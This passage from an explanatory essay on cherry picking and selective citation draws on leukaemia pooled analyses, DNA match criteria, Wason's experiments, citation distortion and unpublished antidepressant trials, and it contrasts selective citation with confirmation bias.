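The other half of the retelling, that later studies found nothing, is wrong about the first major attempts to combine the evidence. Ahlbom, Day and colleagues (2000), in *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, combined individual records from nine studies. Children exposed to at least 0.4 microtesla had twice the risk of leukaemia (confidence interval 1.27 to 3.13), and those below that level had little or no extra risk. The Swedish study was one of the nine, but it supplied only 5 of the 44 highly exposed children with leukaemia. The other eight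 studies included 39 such children, where about 23 would be expected. Greenland and colleagues (2000), in *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields, wire codes, and childhood leukemia*, used twelve studies with field measurements and found an odds ratio of 1.7 for exposures above 0.3 microtesla. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The two analyses share some studies, so they aren't fully independent.

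The association has since faded. Amoon and colleagues (2022), in *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia*, combined four newer studies with nearly 25,000 cases and found an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no effect. Adding the earlier pooled analyses raised it to 1.45, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.20, which still includes 1. Brabant (2022) found the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 1.51 in studies from before 2000 and 1.04 in later ones. The reason is unclear, and Amoon and colleagues list flaws in method, chance and a real decline as possible explanations. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that power lines cause leukaemia. But someone who presents the Swedish result as a fluke that nobody could repeat commits the fallacy of suppressed evidence by leaving out the analyses of 2000.

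### Matching a DNA sample to a suspect

In *Painting the target around the matching profile* (2009), the American researcher William Thompson argues that forensic scientists can change what counts as a match when they compare DNA. A DNA profile lists the two variants, one from each parent, a person has at each of several places in the genome. Samples from crime scenes are often small or damaged, so the test may miss a variant. Laboratories therefore allow some differences between the sample's profile and the suspect's. This is sensible, but more innocent people will match as a result.

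Suppose a DNA sample shows only variant A at one place, and the suspect has A and B. The analyst decides that B was there but failed to show up, and declares a match. If each variant makes up 10 per cent of those in the population, about 2 per cent of people have both A and B, so the match looks impressive. But the analyst could have given the same explanation for anyone with at least one A, which is 19 per cent of people. Over three such places, the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 125,000 using the first figure and about 1 in 146 using the second. The analyst chose the narrower criterion, having both A and B, only after seeing the suspect's profile.

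Krane, in *Interpretation errors in DNA profiling*, recommends that analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and write down their conclusions before they look at the suspect's profile. They can still allow for missing variants, but without knowing whom that allowance will incriminate.

### Whether the order matters

A claim suggested by data can still be true, and the data support it equally well no matter when somebody thought of it. But Venn's barn door example shows why neither point justifies what the marksman did.

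The door has 100 equal squares. A random shot is equally likely to hit any of them, and an expert always hits the one he aims at. A spectator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the man is an expert. If the man chalks square 37 and then hits it, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/100, or 100. Her odds become 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent.

Now suppose he shoots first and chalks square 37 afterwards. The claim "he is an expert who aimed at square 37" still has a likelihood ratio of 100 against a random shot. But before the shot she had no reason to expect him to aim at that square rather than any of the other 99, so this claim had only a hundredth of the probability she gave to his being an expert. The two factors cancel, and her odds that he is an expert are still 1 to 9. The order matters only because she can infer from it how many other claims he could have made in the same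 way.

The penalty is smaller for a claim that was already plausible, as the leukaemia claim was to people who knew the American studies. Very strong evidence can also overcome the penalty. Frontline cites the case of a few workers who developed a very rare liver cancer after exposure to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. The risk ratio was over 200, which is too high to explain away by any reasonable allowance for other patterns that someone might have noticed.

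So learning that a researcher searched widely and didn't mention it is a reason to think the result has less support, but it doesn't show that the result is false. The 64 per cent figure is the chance of a false alarm when there are no real effects. The chance that a particular finding is a false alarm is different, because it also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and how well the test could detect it.

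### What the remedies repair

Testing a claim on new data avoids using the same evidence both to suggest the claim and to test it. A result produced by chance has only about a 1 in 40 probability of being significant in the same direction in a second, independent study. But new studies can repeat the bias of earlier ones. Ahlbom and colleagues thought that chance was an unlikely explanation for the doubled risk they found, but that selection bias might account for some of it. In several of the studies, particularly the American one, the families who agreed to take part for comparison tended to be better off than the families of the sick children. Adding more studies with the same bias would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

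Specifying the analysis in advance prevents researchers from changing their claim to fit the results. Ahlbom and colleagues fixed their main analyses, including the cut-offs, before they began, partly because critics had accused earlier researchers of dredging through data. They also decided beforehand to average each home's readings with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. In the studies that measured fields directly, this gave a relative risk of 1.87, while the ordinary average gave 1.59. If they had chosen afterwards, a reader could reasonably have suspected them of picking the larger number. Planning doesn't solve the problem of many tests, though, because twenty planned tests produce false alarms as often as twenty unplanned ones.

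That problem needs a correction for the number of tests, but it is hard to know what to count. The stronger Swedish result had a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that extreme about once in 200 studies. It would survive Bonferroni's correction for up to ten tests. Four groupings of cancer (leukaemia, nervous-system tumours, lymphoma and all cancers together) at two cut-offs make eight tests, so the result passes. Counting the spot measurements as a second way of assessing exposure makes sixteen, and the result fails, although the tests overlap so much that a correction for sixteen is too severe. Readers can argue about the right number if the researchers have published all their comparisons, but not if some are missing, as with drug trials that a company never publishes.

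## How selective citation differs from confirmation bias

Someone who leaves out unwelcome results may be hiding them, may never have looked for them, or may have read and forgotten them. Psychologists attribute many of the innocent omissions to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects.

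Confirmation bias can affect what people look for, how they judge it and what they remember. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge let people choose whose arguments to read about gun control and affirmative action, and found that they sought out arguments for their own side. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. They rated her abilities above her grade level if they believed her family was well-off, and below it if they believed her family was poor. In another study, people recalled evidence as fitting their theories better than it had.

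Selective citation means citing the studies that support a claim and omitting those that don't, whatever the motive. Because it is a feature of a document, a reader can check for it by comparing the references with the studies that were available, without knowing what the author was thinking. To detect confirmation bias, which is a tendency in a person, psychologists have to watch how people handle evidence under controlled conditions. Nickerson notes that psychologists generally use the term for selectivity that people don't notice in themselves, unlike the deliberate case-building of attorneys and debaters.

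### Guessing a number rule

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment on biased search. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

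One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted the rule, so she announced that it was to add two each time. The actual rule was that the numbers must be in increasing order. Numbers that go up by two always are, so more tests of the same kind could not have revealed her mistake. She found the right answer after 17 minutes, when she tried 1, 4, 9.

Only six students gave the correct rule at their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, while those whose first answer was wrong had tried fewer than four. For every set that agreed with the ideas they had written down, the six had tried about 1.8 that didn't, compared with 0.24 for the others.

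Wason went too far when he compared reasoning from confirming evidence alone with "the selection of facts to justify prejudices". The students had no stake in the rule, and their record sheets showed every set they had tried and every answer. They suppressed nothing, and their evidence was one-sided only because of the questions they had asked.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha doubted that such questions show a bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), they argued that testing cases where one expects a yes is often a sound strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the obvious guesses are narrower than the rule. Suppose instead that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's theory predicts which 100 they are but is right about only 60. If she tests one of the 100 she expects to be ill, there is a 40 per cent chance that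 the result will contradict the theory. The theory also misses 40 ill people among the other 900, so if she tests one of them, the chance is about 4.4 per cent, one-ninth as high.

A student's choice of numbers also doesn't reveal why the student chose them. As Nickerson recounts, the psychologist N. E. Wetherick pointed out in 1962 that someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may hope to confirm that the numbers go up by two, or may want to rule out the idea that they must be even. Wason replied with further data in which many participants showed no understanding of what it means to try to refute a guess. The experiment is good evidence that people often rely on tests that can't expose their mistake, but weak evidence that they do so because they want to be right.

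### The same studies for both sides

People often want to be right about the death penalty. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents from 151 Stanford students they had surveyed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students first saw a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms of it. They rated each study on scales from −8 to 8.

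In the figures that Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern. All 48 students had both studies in front of them, so nobody had withheld any evidence.

After seeing only the results, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported moving in the direction of each study, towards the death penalty after one and away from it after the other. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters reported moving towards the death penalty whichever study they had read, and opponents reported moving away from it. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and work harder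 to refute them, which suggests how this can happen. Someone who looks for flaws only in the unwelcome studies will find most of the flaws there.

The Stanford experiment is more famous for another conclusion, that mixed evidence drives people further apart. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got similar ratings and even larger reported shifts. But they argue that the shifts don't support Lord and colleagues' conclusion. The original study had no control group and relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock report that no replication comparing attitudes measured before and after has found polarization. When they randomly assigned people different mixtures of evidence, both camps moved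 in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence can make people more extreme, but does so infrequently.

The lopsided ratings have replicated better, but they aren't necessarily irrational. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that any given study has an even chance of being sound, that sound studies get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that unsound ones get it half the time. By Bayes' theorem, she should think that a study finding deterrence is 62 per cent likely to be sound, and one finding none only 26 per cent. A reader with the opposite belief should reverse those figures. After reading one study of each kind, both readers should be exactly as confident as before. Similarly, the later experiments found biased-looking ratings but little polarization. Benoît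 and Dubra, in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

The experiment therefore shows that people's beliefs affect how they judge evidence they have in full. It is harder to establish whether beliefs affect that judgment more than they should, because the answer depends on how good people's earlier reasons for those beliefs were. In a draft of a book on persuasion, Coppock concedes that such experiments can show whether information changes attitudes but not what happens in people's minds in between.

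### A claim that spread by citation

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) used published papers to trace a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched a medical literature database for every English-language paper that addressed the claim, and found 242 papers with 675 citations among them.

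Greenberg compared ten papers that reported experimental data on the claim. Four supported it, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the six critical papers.

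A lopsided count doesn't prove a fault by itself, because scientists ought to cite good studies more than bad ones. But Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four favoured papers, and found no paper that criticised the data in the other six, which authors simply left out. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones, one of which it never cited, although it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times. Its researchers must have known about their own results. They may have wanted to hide them, or have sincerely come to think them unimportant, and we can't tell which from a list of references.

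Authors also distorted papers that they did cite. One study had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Other papers presented their sources' hypotheses as fact. In the network, 63 per cent of all citation chains passed through a single review article that contained no new data. A reader would have seen dozens of papers agreeing with one another without realising how few experiments they rested on. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

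Greenberg studied one claim in one field. He chose the claim and classified the citations, though a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which a paper questioning whether the surgery works was cited only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, which covers documents up to 2025, traces citations for familiar figures about food and water. Some citation chains end in a document that gives no source for the figure or doesn't contain it. This differs from selective citation, because a figure can lack support even if nobody has omitted evidence.

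### Trials missing from the journals

An author who cites every published study can still pass on a cherry-picked record if someone chose which studies to publish. To measure this selection, researchers need a list of studies made before anyone knew the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one because companies must register any trial they intend to use to support a drug's approval and say in advance how they will analyse it.

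In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues made the same comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

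| Drugs and FDA verdict | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 newer drugs, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Published articles on the older drugs presented 94 per cent of the trials as positive, while the FDA judged 51 per cent of all the trials positive. Journals presented 11 trials as successes against the FDA's verdict. The planned main outcome in those trials had shown no significant benefit. The articles highlighted a different, favourable result instead, and nine didn't report the planned outcome at all.

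The journals also made the drugs' average advantage over a placebo look about a third larger than it was, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31. Including the missing trials refutes the conclusion that nearly every trial succeeds, but the drugs still did better than a placebo in the full record.

Reporting improved for the newer drugs. Journals faithfully reported 47 per cent of the unfavourable trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs (by the follow-up's count, which differs slightly from the original). The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. These figures depend heavily on a few products, since five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone.

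In the 2008 study, Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The later improvement followed new rules on registering trials and reporting their results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, although lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped. The improvement doesn't show why the earlier trials were missing, because a public register exposes a missing trial whether somebody deliberately hid it or merely neglected to write it up.

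### Bias without omission, and omission without bias

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reviews the research on deterrence. She cites every study and reports every result accurately, but dismisses the unfavourable studies for a weakness that the favourable ones share. This is confirmation bias without selective citation. Her readers have all the evidence, so they can notice the double standard and correct for it.

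Suppose a defence lawyer looks for evidence on both sides, judges it fairly, remembers it and concludes that her client is probably guilty. In court, she presents only the evidence that helps him. She omits the rest because that is her job, so her selectivity isn't a sign of confirmation bias.

### How one can lead to the other

Confirmation bias can lead an author to cite selectively without intending to mislead. An author who searches mainly for supporting studies, finds fault with the others and then forgets them will write a one-sided list of references and believe it is complete. The author may still be able to see the other side. Nickerson reports that people asked for reasons on a controversial issue tend to give reasons for their own side, but that participants in one study could give opposing reasons when explicitly asked.

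In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain confirmation bias, which looks like a serious defect if the purpose of reasoning is to help individuals reach true beliefs. People who want to persuade have little use for arguments against their own position, so we should expect them to look for supporting ones. But listeners have an interest in not being misled, so people should be more demanding when they judge somebody else's argument. The theory therefore predicts that people will reason better when they argue with those who disagree than when they think alone.

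Some of the evidence comes from another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but few people choose the 7. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone found the answer, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If the groups had succeeded only when some member would have solved the puzzle alone, the figure would have been about 40 per cent, so discussion itself seems to have helped.

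That supports the prediction about groups, but it is much weaker evidence about what reasoning is for, because discussion could improve reasoning that had some other purpose. The theory also explains Wason's number task less well, since the students had nobody to persuade. Klayman and Ha's explanation, that people use a generally sound strategy in a situation where it fails, seems better for that task.

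Still, if Mercier and Sperber are right, an author writing alone is in a bad position because no one is there to object. Readers may even reward one-sidedness. In a 1995 study that Nickerson cites, many people rated one-sided arguments higher than two-sided ones, which counts against Suber's confidence that two-sided arguments usually win.

Advocacy can also create bias, so a defence lawyer who begins with an even-handed view of her client's case may not keep it. Nickerson concludes from the experimental evidence that people who weighed evidence fairly before taking a position may stop doing so afterwards, because their main aim becomes defending that position. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested the effect of taking a side. They gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked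 them to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When the participants learned their roles before reading the documents, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards.

### Whether cherry picking is a form of confirmation bias

Some accounts class cherry picking as a form of confirmation bias because the two so often occur together. This classification has some merit, since Nickerson's concept of confirmation bias covers unwitting selectivity in both searching for and using evidence, and so includes an author who omits studies without noticing. He also admits that deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice.

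As a general classification, though, it wrongly equates cherry picking with one of its causes. It leaves out the lawyer and fits organisations poorly. The 22 unfavourable antidepressant trials may have gone unpublished because of decisions by many sponsors, authors and editors. An editor who rejects inconclusive results as dull may have no opinion about the drug, but still helps make the published record one-sided.

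Classifying selective citation as confirmation bias makes criticism harder to prove and easier to evade. A critic who says that a review omits six relevant papers makes a claim anyone can check, and the author can reply by explaining why those papers don't count. A critic who says that the author had confirmation bias has to show what went on in the author's mind. The author can reply, perhaps truthfully, that they tried to be fair, without explaining why the six papers were left out.
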